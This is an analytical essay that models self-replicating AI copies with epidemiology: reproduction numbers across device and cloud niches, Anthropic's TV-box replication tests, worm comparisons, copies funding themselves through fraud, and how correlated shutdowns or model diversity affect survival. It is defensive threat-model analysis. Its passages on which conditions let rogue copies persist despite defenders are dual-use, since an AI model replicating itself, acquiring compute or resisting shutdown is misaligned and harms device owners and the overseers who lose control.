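A *niche* is a class of hosts with its own difficulty of entry, computing power and removal rate. Clark expects some self-replicating agents to occupy "ecological niches" and live off existing infrastructure. At least four such niches seem plausible.

| Niche | Entry cost | Computing power | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household devices | Low, as many have weak passwords and get no updates | Very low | Low, unless internet providers step in |
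| Rented cloud machines | Money and an account | Whatever the copy can pay for | High once payments stop or the provider closes the account |
| Stolen model-access accounts | A working password or key | That of the provider's model, up to the account's limit | High once the owner or provider notices |
| Data-centre processors | High, as they sit inside guarded networks | Very high | Probably high, as owners monitor them and want them for other work |

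The table is mostly judgement, since nobody has measured removal rates for AI copies in any of these niches. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes Anthropic's researchers on similar possibilities. They are unsure whether replication will be a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure devices, a model that quickly breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for computing credits.

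In ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre suggests that an AI system could enter the cloud niche by contacting a cloud provider and finding a way to run on hardware its developer does not control. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology.

Copies in the model-access niche don't need to move any weights. The essay *personality self replicators* discusses agents that spread while the model stays on someone else's servers. These agents don't have to transfer very large files or get past the safeguards some companies have introduced against weight theft. Such an agent still counts as a copy, and its host is the account. It stops when the provider closes that account.

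The Mirai botnet gives a rough idea of the removal rate for household devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), 92% of Mirai infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74% when nobody notified them. If infections disappear at a constant rate, they last 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without, so quarantine nearly halves R. But restarting a device removed Mirai, so a copy that survived restarts would last much longer on devices whose owners did nothing, and quarantine would matter more.

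### The next-generation matrix

Epidemiologists deal with several kinds of host by using a next-generation matrix. Each entry gives the average number of new copies that one copy in a given niche starts in the same or another niche before it is removed. Adapted from the formula that Wu and colleagues use for unsafe behaviour, an entry for AI copies is

(attempts per day × chance of success) / removal rate,

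where the attempts go from the first niche to the second and the removal rate is that of the first. Suppose a copy on a household device lasts 100 days on average, tries to open a cloud account every ten days and succeeds 3% of the time. It then starts 0.3 cloud copies on average.

The following matrix describes two niches.

| | Started by one household copy | Started by one cloud copy |
|---|---|---|
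| New household copies | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New cloud copies | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A household copy starts only 0.8 other copies in homes, and a cloud copy starts only 0.6 others in the cloud, so neither group can sustain itself on its own. Yet a population that begins with 100 household copies grows.

| Generation | Household copies | Cloud copies | Total | Total without crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
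| 1 | 80 | 30 | 110 | 80 |
| 2 | 76 | 42 | 118 | 64 |
| 3 | 78 | 48 | 126 | 51 |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 133 | 41 |

After a few generations the mix settles at about 61% household and 39% cloud copies. Each generation is then about 1.06 times as large as the one before. This factor is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it takes over the role of R. For two niches it is

R = 0.7 + √(0.1² + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 1.06,

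where 0.7 is the average of the two within-niche values and 0.1 is half the difference between them.

The population grows because each household copy leads, by way of the cloud, to more than one new household copy on average. A household copy and its descendants within homes total 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies. These five start 1.5 copies in the cloud, which together with their own cloud descendants total 3.75. Those 3.75 copies then start 1.5 new household copies.

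A cloud provider that traced only the copies started from its own machines would measure 0.6 and expect the population to die out. But the number of copies on those machines would keep rising, because new ones would keep arriving from homes.

Defenders could bring R below one in this example by closing either route between the niches, which would leave R at 0.8, or by reducing the traffic on one route by more than a third. They could also raise the removal rate by a little over 10% in homes or 20% in the cloud. The increase needed is smaller in homes, but a cloud provider is better placed to act. Speeding up removal in homes by the same factor as quarantine did for Mirai would reduce R to about 0.78.

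Below the threshold, the niche where an outbreak starts affects its size. If both cross-niche values were halved, R would be 0.9. The single-host formula 1/(1 − R) would then give an average of 10 copies per founder, whereas the matrix gives 11 for a household founder and 8 for a cloud founder.

R still doesn't give a doubling time, and the doubling time is harder to work out with several kinds of host because a generation might take months in homes but only days in the cloud.

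### When thresholds merge

Suppose a better model multiplies every entry in the matrix by the same factor. Without crossing between homes and the cloud, a 25% improvement lets copies sustain themselves in homes, and a 67% improvement lets them do so in the cloud. These thresholds are separate, and passing the first does not help copies in the cloud. With the crossing in the example, there is only one threshold, and the population has already passed it. The overall reproduction number would stay above one even if every entry fell by 5%.

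If copies cross between the niches in both directions, even rarely, there is mathematically a single threshold. If the cross-niche values were a tenth as large, growth in both niches would begin at an improvement of 24%. The cloud's own threshold of 67% would still matter in practice. If defenders cut the cloud off from homes, the cloud copies would die out below that threshold but could persist above it.

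If copies can move from homes to the cloud but never back, each kind of host has its own threshold. Growth in homes would keep adding copies to the cloud, but the cloud copies could not help a declining population of copies in homes recover.

The Indian Express quotes a prediction from Anthropic's post on self-replicating models that slow replicators would be a "bellwether" for faster ones that can enter better-protected machines or steal access keys. That fits separate thresholds, with replication becoming self-sustaining on household devices first and serving as a warning. But the post also says that a mixed swarm of models on different hardware might be a more realistic worst case. If such a swarm moved easily between kinds of hardware, a single threshold would fit better. Replication would not have to become self-sustaining on any one kind first, so a defender waiting for a household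 botnet might get no warning.

The Toronto worm shows that niches can also support one another without exchanging copies. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, machines too weak to run the model send their reasoning queries to captured machines with graphics processors. This lets the worm use devices that would be useless if each copy had to run the model locally. The matrix doesn't fully describe this arrangement, because it assumes that copies act independently. A hundred weak devices that rely on one processor can't do a hundred times as much as one such device, and all of them stop if defenders find the processor.

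### Well-connected hosts and superspreading

Hosts also differ within a niche, most obviously in how many other machines they can reach. Suppose 99% of machines have ten connections and 1% have 1,000, for an average of about 20. A copy that spreads along a random connection lands on one of the well-connected machines half the time, because so many connections lead there. The average new host therefore has about 500 connections. If each connection offers the same chance of a new copy, R reaches one when that chance is about 0.2%. If every machine had 20 connections, the chance would have to be about 5%.

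In 2001, the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied the extreme case of this. On some very uneven networks, the average number of connections at a newly infected machine grows without bound as the network gets larger. In an infinite network of this kind, any infection rate above zero is enough for an infection to persist. The threshold in R is still one, although this result is often described as the disappearance of the epidemic threshold. Only the minimum infection rate needed to reach R = 1 disappears.

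Real networks are finite, so some minimum success chance per connection remains, and it can fall very slowly as the network grows. In a network where every machine has at least three connections and the share with more than k connections falls as 1/k², the same calculation gives a minimum of about 10% with a thousand machines and about 3% with a billion.

AI copies may also be too slow to benefit much from well-connected hosts. The calculation assumes that a copy tries all of its host's connections, as a simple worm might. If a copy has time for only 20 attempts before it is removed, 980 of the 1,000 connections go unused. In the first example, copies would then average 15 attempts each and need a success rate of about 7%, which is higher than they would need in the even network. Well-connected hosts would still help a fast copy in a data centre, but they would not help much if each attempt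 took days.

Unevenness can also work against replicators. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues showed in 2005 that in several diseases a few people cause most of the new cases, a pattern they called superspreading. At the same R, more unevenness makes an outbreak more likely to die out, because most cases infect nobody. With the degree of unevenness they estimated for SARS, a single case at R = 2 would start a lasting epidemic about 16% of the time, compared with 50% in the birth-death process.

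Suppose one AI copy in twenty lands on a powerful cluster and starts 40 others, while the rest start none. R is two, but a single founder has only a 4% chance of establishing a lasting population, while a hundred founders have a 98% chance. Defenders could reduce R to zero by securing the clusters, but cleaning up the other 95% of hosts would have no effect.

Unevenness among hosts helps copies only if the hosts that produce many copies are also easy to reach. In the network example they are, so unevenness raises R. In the cluster example, unevenness leaves R at two and lowers only the chance of survival.

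### Why R has to be estimated for each deployment

Wu and colleagues treat R as something to estimate for each deployment. In the simplest version of their account, R is the number of other sessions an affected session passes its state to while it lasts, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour.

They tested something close to that second factor. In 20 scenarios, they gave agents unfinished work in which another model was about to take a prohibited action, and told them to continue. Across the four models in the main comparison, 40% to 95% of agents took the prohibited action, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. If these figures were the chance of adoption, R would exceed one once each affected session passed its state to between 1.1 and 2.5 others. But they did not measure whether agents would pass the behaviour on, and the unsafe work came from a model with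 weakened refusals.

The number of contacts depends on how people set up the systems. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups for evaluating agents, each meant to keep runs apart. In one, the default settings let the researchers start a small service in one run and read from it in another. Switching off the network in the receiving run blocked this. Another setup gave each run its own network, and the same kind of request failed. The same model could therefore have an R above one in the first setup and, if no other path connected the runs, an R of zero in the second.

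They did not estimate R itself, and write that doing so would take experiments on whole clusters with detailed monitoring. For each copy that starts a new system, investigators would need to know the niche of both parent and offspring. Four niches give sixteen parent-offspring pairings to estimate, and some of the most important may depend on events too rare for a short test to record. An estimate from a test network would also omit any routes that the network lacks.

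### Anthropic's television boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a post about its experiments on household devices. Zhou and Freeman of the company's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, reported separate tests of whether cheap devices can run a useful model and whether a model can spread across a network.

For the first test, they bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and split the open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B across them. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, each box held two of the model's layers. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 a day. Tom's Hardware notes that these boxes had 4 gigabytes of memory, more than many such devices have.

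The replication test used eight machines in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of the five trials and seven in the other. On each machine it reached, it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The other open-weight models failed unless GLM-5.2 directed them, even when they could ask a larger model for help. The Korea Times reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also succeeded.

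The break-in was trivial because the researchers had left an access port open without a password, and they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, which takes up more than a terabyte, ran on a separate server throughout.

The successful trials therefore provide little evidence about whether household devices could sustain the spread on their own. While the server was running, GLM-5.2 could direct the spread from one device to the next, much as an agent with a stolen model-access account might. If someone had switched the server off, only the installed Llama models could have continued, and no small model had completed the sequence. The household entry of the matrix was effectively zero for models that fit on the devices, even though the agents reached nearly every device in the test.

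Slow set-up is another obstacle. Anthropic estimated from the machines' speed and the amount of text needed for set-up that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new host, and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. Zhou and Freeman's post gives a doubling time of days. A set-up time of at least 28 hours on such machines is hard to reconcile with the doubling time of roughly one day given in Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*.

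### Counting copies on divided models

Michael Bailey, whom Bonifacic interviewed, objects that a model split across devices is unlike a worm. A machine infected with an ordinary worm can infect the next machine by itself, but one television box with two layers of a model can do nothing alone. All 15 boxes together make one copy, so capturing another box doesn't add a copy until there are enough boxes for a second.

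Counting infected devices would therefore greatly overstate the population of copies. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that two million television boxes, about as many as in the Kimwolf botnet, could run some 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, with a combined output equal to that of about 40 H100 processors. Palisade's Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100s per copy, so 20 such hosts would have about as much computing power as the whole botnet. This is another reason to count each niche separately, since a copy on television boxes and one in a data centre can do very different amounts of work.

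Splitting a model across devices also creates a minimum viable number of devices. If a copy needs 15 boxes and only 14 remain, the model cannot run or capture replacements, and the remaining boxes gradually drop out. The critical population size is then 15 boxes, even though they hold only one copy. Unlike the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model, it does not depend on extra members improving the success rate. A smaller model or boxes with more memory would lower it.

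A divided copy is also fragile because losing any one box can stop it. If boxes drop out after 10.4 days on average, as infections did in the Mirai comparison without quarantine, a group of 15 loses one every 17 hours. At Gemma's speed, it would lose four to nine boxes while setting up one new host. It could survive only with many spare boxes or a much faster way of adding them. If boxes last three years on average, the group loses one every 73 days and could set up 12 to 25 hosts in that time.

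The doubling time depends on whether the model has to work out every installation from scratch. Fifteen separate installations at 71 to 150 hours each would take one copy 44 to 94 days. If it solved the problem once and then used ordinary code for identical machines, it might need less than a week. Tom's Hardware describes this kind of hybrid, in which a model handles only the unfamiliar cases, as a way to avoid running a model on every device. A doubling time of days is plausible for a hybrid, but not for a divided model that has to reason through every installation.

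### The critics and the projection

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. He calls the post an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". Other sceptics argued that models are too large to move efficiently and would not have access to enough computing power to operate independently.

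The measurements support much of this criticism. Two million compromised devices would provide little computing power, and moving model weights and messages between them would create conspicuous traffic. But a population can sustain itself on very little power if nobody removes it, so the sceptics have a stronger case against rapid growth than against slow persistence. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, worried instead that such a worm could improvise ways into devices.

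Anthropic projects that a model with no more than about 30 billion parameters could reach the required ability by the end of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the projection extrapolates from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. It therefore assumes that small models will get better at replication as they improve on other tasks. Its standard is GLM-5.2's success in the simplified test. A small model that met this standard could spread between open devices, but its R might still be far below one on devices that require a real break-in. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered the post more of a hypothetical than a prediction.

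In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune repeated the projection unchanged and still described the danger as theoretical. To confirm the projection, researchers would need a small model to complete the eight-device test while running on the devices themselves, without a separate server. To show that household devices could sustain a population, they would then have to repeat the test with ordinary access controls and let devices drop out at a realistic rate.

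## What finite computing resources do to the threshold

Even if household devices could sustain a population of AI copies, the number of copies could never exceed what those devices can run. Palisade's simulator did not include this limit because it assumed unlimited targets. The limit affects how large the population can get, not whether it starts growing. While only a few copies are running, nearly every suitable host is free, so R is the same with a thousand hosts as with a million, provided that copies find hosts equally easily in both cases. When R is above 1, the size of the population depends on the number of suitable hosts and on what happens to a host after it loses its copy.

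### How full the pool gets

Some hosts become available again as soon as their copy disappears, like a camera that still has its default password after a restart. Let R be the reproduction number in an empty pool and x the share of hosts that copies occupy. If attempts land at random, a share x of them hits occupied hosts, so each copy starts only R(1 − x) others. The population settles when this equals one, at

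x = 1 − 1/R.

The endemic levels of 95% to 97% in the AgentWorm projection follow from this formula.

Other hosts work only once, because their owners patch them after removing the copy. Let z be the share of all hosts that ever run a copy. Together, these copies make an average of Rz attempts per host that would succeed if the host were free. When attempts land at random, a given host escapes all of them with probability e^(−Rz). Since the share of hosts that escape is also 1 − z,

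z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

| R in an empty pool | Reusable hosts: share occupied in the long run | Single-use hosts: share ever occupied | Single-use hosts: largest share occupied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1% | 2% | 0.005% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 98% | 40% |

Both shares are zero at R = 1 and rise continuously as R increases. A model that barely crosses the threshold therefore gains only a small part of the pool, although 1% of a million reusable hosts is still 10,000 copies.

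When copies can use each host only once, their population eventually dies out, but only after using more hosts than it takes to bring R down to one. If R starts at 2, it falls to one when half of the hosts have been used. The number of running copies peaks at that point, with copies on 15% of the hosts, and they go on to use another 30% of the pool before they die out. If defenders removed all the copies at the peak, they would save that 30%, and a new outbreak could not take off because too few unused hosts would be left.

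### How a small pool blurs the threshold

The formulas describe averages in a large pool. In a small pool, an outbreak at R = 1.1 may look much like one at R = 0.9. In *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky calculated how wide this range around R = 1 is when an outbreak starts from one founder and each host can be used only once.

Suppose R is exactly one. In an unlimited pool, the chance of an outbreak with n copies in total falls as n^(−3/2), so large outbreaks are rare but common enough to make the average infinite. In a pool of H hosts, there is a largest size M that outbreaks practically never exceed, and the average is then about √M. An outbreak of that size has used up M hosts, which lowers R to 1 − M/H. From the formula 1/(1 − R), an outbreak at that value averages H/M copies. Setting H/M equal to √M gives

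M ≈ H^(2/3),

and an average outbreak of about H^(1/3) copies. An R slightly below one is indistinguishable from one if 1/(1 − R) is at least as large as this average. The uncertain zone therefore extends about H^(−1/3) to either side of one. In Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's simulations, which covered pools from a thousand to a billion hosts, the average outbreak grew as H to the power 0.334, very close to the predicted third.

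| Hosts | Largest likely outbreak at R = 1 | Uncertain zone, single-use hosts | Uncertain zone, reusable hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 10 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.97 to 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.999 to 1.001 |

The outbreak sizes are for single-use hosts, and all the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The last column uses a result from Lalley's *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models* (2007) that the zone shrinks as H^(−1/2) when hosts can be reused. The zone is narrower than for single-use hosts because an outbreak does not permanently use up the pool of hosts.

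The first row applies to experiments like the Toronto team's, which used a network of 33 machines. On a network that small, researchers could not tell from how far a replicator spread that an R of 1.2 put it above the threshold, although they could still estimate R by recording which copy started which. In a pool of millions of devices, the threshold is precise again.

Above the uncertain zone, chance has less influence on outbreaks that survive their early phase. According to *Solution of an infection model near threshold*, these outbreaks reach a size close to z. That is why the large outbreaks in Thompson and colleagues' simulations at R = 2 infected about 80% of the population.

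Lalley points out that an epidemic in a finite population always ends, whatever the infection rate, because sooner or later all the remaining lines of infection die out together. If copies last ten days on average and R is 1.1, a pool of 100 reusable hosts would be clear of copies after roughly six months, and a pool of 1,000 after about two decades, much as in the earlier feedback model.

### Copies that share what they have

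The gradual rise of the settled population depends on wasted attempts, and AI copies can avoid some of them. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, copies reserve a target before attacking it and skip machines that other copies already hold. If copies could always find a free host without extra effort, R would stay at its starting value until the pool was full. Copies would then eventually fill almost every host whenever R started above one, so the settled share would jump from zero to nearly 100% at the threshold.

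Sharing processors can have a similar effect. Suppose a population has 100 processors, each able to run one copy at full speed, and keeps them when individual copies disappear. Up to 100 copies can run at full speed. Beyond that, each copy gets less computing time and starts others more slowly, so the population settles at 100 × R. At R = 2, that is 200 copies running at half speed. At R = 1.01 it is 101 copies, while at R = 0.99 the population eventually dies out. The final size therefore jumps at the threshold, but growth just above it is so slow that the jump would take years to appear.

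The same processors could instead run 50 copies at double speed, if the software allows it. Those 50 would do as much work as 100 ordinary copies, and defenders would have half as many to find.

### Buying more computing power

A virus can't pay for more people to infect, whereas an AI copy might earn money and rent another machine. Suppose each copy earns w dollars a day, pays c in rent and saves the rest until it has K dollars, the cost of setting up another copy. It then starts (w − c)/K copies a day, so

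R = (w − c)/(Kd).

If a copy earns $200 a day, pays $100 in rent, needs $500 to set up another and lasts ten days on average, R is 2. A 50% rise in rent, to $150, halves the surplus and lowers R to 1, which stops growth. If income instead falls to $140 while rent stays at $100, R is 0.8, so the population shrinks even though every copy can pay its own rent.

Copies may face such pressure without anyone trying to stop them. Legitimate companies bid for the same processors and sell the same services, often with stronger models and lower costs. A model that could have sold its services at a good profit two years earlier may no longer find buyers.

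Reinvestment raises the ceiling only while extra copies bring in extra income. Suppose all copies draw on the same market, worth $1 million a day. Each needs $150 a day for rent and its share of the cost of replacing lost copies, so the market can support about 6,700 copies. Halving the setup cost would double R from 2 to 4 but raise the ceiling by only 20%, to 8,000. Defenders who shrink the market, for instance by blocking a type of fraud, lower the ceiling in proportion.

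Income from copies on stolen machines can also support copies on rented machines that don't earn enough to cover their own costs. Suppose 1,000 copies on stolen machines each produce a surplus of $20 a day, while each copy on a rented machine earns $100 a day and costs $150 to run. The surplus covers the losses of 400 copies on rented machines, which raises the total to 1,400. If defenders recovered the stolen machines, the copies on rented machines would die out too.

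Breaking into a data centre could yield far more computing power, but the attack itself uses a lot. A commenter on the LessWrong post *adaptive agentic worms are here* cites an estimate that the Hugging Face attack used computing power worth $200,000 to $1 million at retail prices. The commenter guesses that software built only for attacking might need $1,000 to $10,000. A copy with a surplus of $100 a day could save enough for a $1,000 attack in ten days, but would need over five years to save $200,000. If these guesses are roughly right, R could depend as much on the efficiency of an attack as on its success rate.

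### Rival intruders

Other intruders may also have taken the machines that copies need. Mirai, for example, shut down competing malware on the devices it infected. If two populations compete for the same reusable hosts and neither can evict the other, the one with the higher R in an empty pool usually wins. A population with an R of 4 fills 75% of the hosts. Only a quarter are then free, so a newcomer whose R would be 2 in an empty pool has an R of 0.5 and dies out. To grow, it would need an empty-pool R above 4.

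This protects hosts from weak newcomers but doesn't help the hosts' owners, who already have an intruder. It can also mislead defenders into thinking that a newcomer is unable to spread. If they removed only the established population, the newcomer's R would return to 2, and it would start spreading for the first time.

### When R falls because hosts run out

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures this effect in AI agents. As in the AgentWorm experiment, malicious instructions spread between agents that were already running, so no new copies of the agents appeared. Each agent had a private memory and could not contact the others. The instructions spread through files that the agents read and wrote at the request of their simulated users.

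In the largest tests, 30 agents handled about 190 tasks in up to 60 time steps, and three files carried the instructions at the start. The researchers ran each of four models on three such networks and used the records to work out which agent had probably infected which.

| Model | R for agents infected by step 15 | R for agents infected in steps 16 to 30 | Agents infected by the end | Share expected from early R |
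|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | 60–80% | 58% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 77–97% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 90–100% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 90–100% | 71% |

R fell below one for every model as uninfected agents ran out, although nobody had improved the defences. Agents rarely lost the instructions once they had stored them, so they behaved like single-use hosts. The last column therefore uses the single-use formula, adjusted for three founders among 30 agents. Its predictions fit Kimi-K2.6 and roughly fit GPT-5.6 Luna but are too low for the other two models. One likely reason is that early R understates R in an empty pool, since between a fifth and a third of agents had the instructions by step 15.

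These estimates rest on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. One Kimi-K2.6 agent infected 19 others, and without that agent the model's early R would be about 1.4. With 30 agents, the uncertain zone extends to about 1.3, so Luna's R of 1.32 is weak evidence that it was above the threshold. The late R values are somewhat too low because agents infected late had less time to infect others before the run ended.

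Such an outbreak can still be dangerous when R is low at the end. The files stayed in circulation, and one of them infected 14 agents directly over 41 time steps. In another run, a line of infection stalled for 23 steps and then resumed. If new employees had joined with clean agents, there would have been more agents to infect, and R could have risen again. Clearing an agent's memory would also have made it possible to infect that agent again, unless someone removed the infected files.

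### The Witty worm

A small pool of vulnerable computers offers little protection against a fast worm. In March 2004, the Witty worm attacked security products from one company, Internet Security Systems. Colleen Shannon and David Moore of CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found that it infected about 12,000 computers and reached most of the vulnerable ones within about 45 minutes. The worm gradually destroyed the machines it ran on by damaging data on their disks, but it spread much faster than it destroyed them, so its R was still well above one.

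With 12,000 targets among roughly four billion internet addresses, about one random attempt in 360,000 finds a target. A worm that tried 400 addresses a second would need 15 minutes to find each new host, so it could spread from a hundred hosts to the whole pool in little more than an hour. An AI copy that spent 45 minutes on each random address would need about 30 years per new host. To spread quickly, it would have to use ordinary scanning software to find suitable hosts and save its reasoning for breaking in. If it could do that, the rarity of its hosts would limit the number of copies but would not give defenders much time.

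### Estimates of how much computing power copies could obtain

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) examined how large a population of escaped copies could become and found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. Copies that captured 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as colleagues or suppliers, would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might rent processors through shell companies or buy gaming processors, which METR estimated supplied about a tenth of the computing power then used to run AI models. They could hide by spreading over many small sites.

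METR nevertheless gave the topic somewhat lower priority afterwards, because it was unclear whether such a population would be an important source of large-scale damage. That judgement is about harm and is compatible with R above one. METR's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident does not test the earlier estimate, because OpenAI supplied the computing power those agents ran on.

If an H100 processor costs $2 an hour and each copy needs two, as Qwen3.5-122B did in Palisade's tests, a copy costs about $35,000 a year to run. An income of $300 million would then support about 8,600 copies, before any spending on replacements. That would be a large criminal operation, though its spending on computing would be small by the AI industry's standards.

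Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025), a variation on other forecasters' AI 2027 scenario, describes much faster growth. Copies start to spread in mid-2026 after a developer openly releases a capable model, and about 100,000 are running by November. Some 70% of them pursue income and spend most of it on more computing power. The population has not yet reached saturation in November, and it grows tenfold by about April 2027, after criminals obtain a stronger model. It then grows by only another 70% by the middle of that year.

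At the same prices, 100,000 copies would cost $3.5 billion a year, more than ten times the income in the METR example. If every ten copies shared the processors that one copy needs to run at full speed, the cost would fall to $350 million. The scenario's figure is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's example unless most copies are slow, run smaller models or use stolen machines.

Reports from 2026 describe nothing close to the scenario's 100,000 copies. Open-weight models did copy themselves from machine to machine in tests that spring, roughly when Ånestrand expected the ability to appear. But the largest unauthorised group, the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident, could not replace the agents it lost. Experts were still arguing in October over whether AI could spread this way outside a laboratory, while in the scenario governments were already assembling teams to hunt the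 copies down. A small population could have escaped notice, but 100,000 copies looking for money would probably have left many victims.

R could still be above one even though there is no population of replicating AIs. Perhaps nobody has released a capable copy, or the few that escaped died out by chance. A commenter on *adaptive agentic worms are here* gave a 20% chance that AI worms would appear by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance that people would see them in the wild by the end of 2027.

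## What happens when copies that share a model can be shut down together

The survival formula 1 − (1/R)^n assumes that copies disappear for unrelated reasons, but a thousand copies that depend on one company's servers can all stop within a minute.

Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 10% chance of disappearing on a given day. If they disappear independently, the average daily loss is 100, and on most days between 80 and 120 disappear. If instead one event has a 10% chance of removing them all, the average is still 100, but each day's loss is either zero or 1,000. Having more copies evens out independent losses but doesn't reduce the share lost to an event that affects every copy.

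In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations of 100 in conditions that switched at random between good and bad. A formula that treated the 100 lines as independent gave the wrong survival rate, because every line went through the same bad generations. The formula was correct when each individual had its own history of good and bad conditions.

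### The average of log R

Mathematicians call this kind of model a branching process in a random environment. All members of a generation share the same R, and chance sets a new R for the next generation. W. L. Smith and W. Wilkinson (1969) and K. B. Athreya and S. Karlin (1971) showed that such a population can last forever only if the average of ln R is above zero, as Comets and Yoshida (2009) recount in *Branching Random Walks in Space-Time Random Environment*. This condition is stricter than an average R above one, because growth over many generations depends on the product of the R values, and one very small value can cancel many large ones.

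Suppose R is 2 in 90% of generations and 0.001 in the other 10%. The average R is 1.8, which looks comfortably supercritical. But the average of ln R is

0.9 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.001 ≈ 0.624 − 0.691 = −0.067,

so the population eventually dies out. A thousandfold loss takes ten doublings to make good, and there are on average only nine good generations for every bad one.

The average size is misleading here because it comes almost entirely from the few populations that avoid every shock. After 20 generations, about 12% of populations have had no shock and are a million times their original size, which brings the average to about 127,000 times the original size. A typical population has had two shocks and has shrunk to about a quarter of its original size.

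The outcome depends on how many copies survive each shock. If the shocks removed 99% of copies instead of 99.9%, the average of ln R would be +0.16 and the population could grow. Nine doublings multiply a population by 512, so the break-even point is one survivor in 512. In the long run, the population therefore declines if a defender misses one copy in a thousand, but can grow if the defender misses ten.

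The theorem has a second condition, which fails if some shocks leave no survivors. In that case extinction is certain in the long run, however fast the population grows between shocks.

Defenders cannot predict how long extinction will take from the average of ln R alone. Okabe and colleagues held that average at a value that guarantees eventual extinction and varied how widely R fluctuated. More populations were still alive after 100 generations when R fluctuated more widely. A defender who only needs to get through the next year therefore also needs to know how often shocks come and how severe they are.

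### Two model families

Now suppose that the copies belong to two model families, and each shock hits only one of them. Each family faces the same odds as before, independently of the other, and after every generation the larger family refills the smaller until they are equal. If neither suffers a shock, the total doubles. If one does, the survivors' doubling almost exactly makes up for the loss. Only when both suffer a shock in the same generation, which happens 1% of the time, does the total fall to a thousandth. The average of ln R becomes

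0.81 × ln 2 + 0.18 × ln 1.0005 + 0.01 × ln 0.001 ≈ +0.49.

The population can now survive, although either family alone would die out. There is still a threshold where the average of ln R is zero, but diversity has moved the population from below it to above it.

The two families don't need to be fully independent.

| Share of shocks to one family that also hit the other | Average of ln R | Typical growth per generation |
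|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | +0.49 | 64% |
| 50% | +0.24 | 28% |
| 80% | +0.06 | 6% |
| 90% | −0.005 | −0.5% |
| 100% | −0.07 | −6% |

Diversity keeps the population from dying out until about nine in ten shocks hit both families. But the example also favors the copies by assuming that each family can quickly install the other. In Palisade's tests, Claude could install Qwen, but Qwen had no access to Claude's weights. If neither family can install the other, both die out, as each would alone.

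Ecologists have found the same effect in animals and plants. A sink is a habitat where a population would die out without immigrants. Jansen and Yoshimura showed in *Populations can persist in an environment consisting of sink habitats only* (1998) that a population spread over several sinks can persist if conditions fluctuate. In *Stochastic population growth in spatially heterogeneous environments* (2017), Hening, Nguyen and Yin proved that movement between two sinks can never save the population if their fluctuations are perfectly correlated. They cite earlier work in which movement sometimes saved it when the correlation was weak. Comets and Yoshida likewise found that a population scattered over places that fluctuate separately can survive where a population with one shared environment would die out.

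Timing therefore matters to defenders. *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment*, which deals with amphibians and reptiles, describes harm to several local populations at once as potentially the most damaging, because few animals are left nearby to recolonise. In the two-family example, defenders strike each family in a tenth of generations. With the same number of strikes, they fail if they strike the families independently and succeed if they strike both together.

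### How much a larger population helps

Once copies fill their available hosts, the remaining threat to their survival is a run of bad luck. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, calculated the average survival time of a population at its maximum size. If members die independently, survival time grows almost exponentially with that size. If shocks hit the whole population together, it grows only as a power of the maximum size when long-run growth is positive, and as the logarithm of that size when the shocks make long-run growth negative.

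The next table applies Lande's solution to copies that double every month until they reach their maximum number, with random shocks that each remove 99.9% of them.

| Maximum population | Average survival with a shock every 20 months | Average survival with a shock every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 years | 22 months |
| 1 million | 22 years | 39 months |
| 100 million | 51 years | 56 months |

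A population a hundred times as large lasts two to three times as long if a shock comes every 20 months, but only 17 months longer if one comes every eight months. If copies had the same doubling time and an R of 2 but were lost only independently, a population limited to 100 would on average last longer than the present age of the universe.

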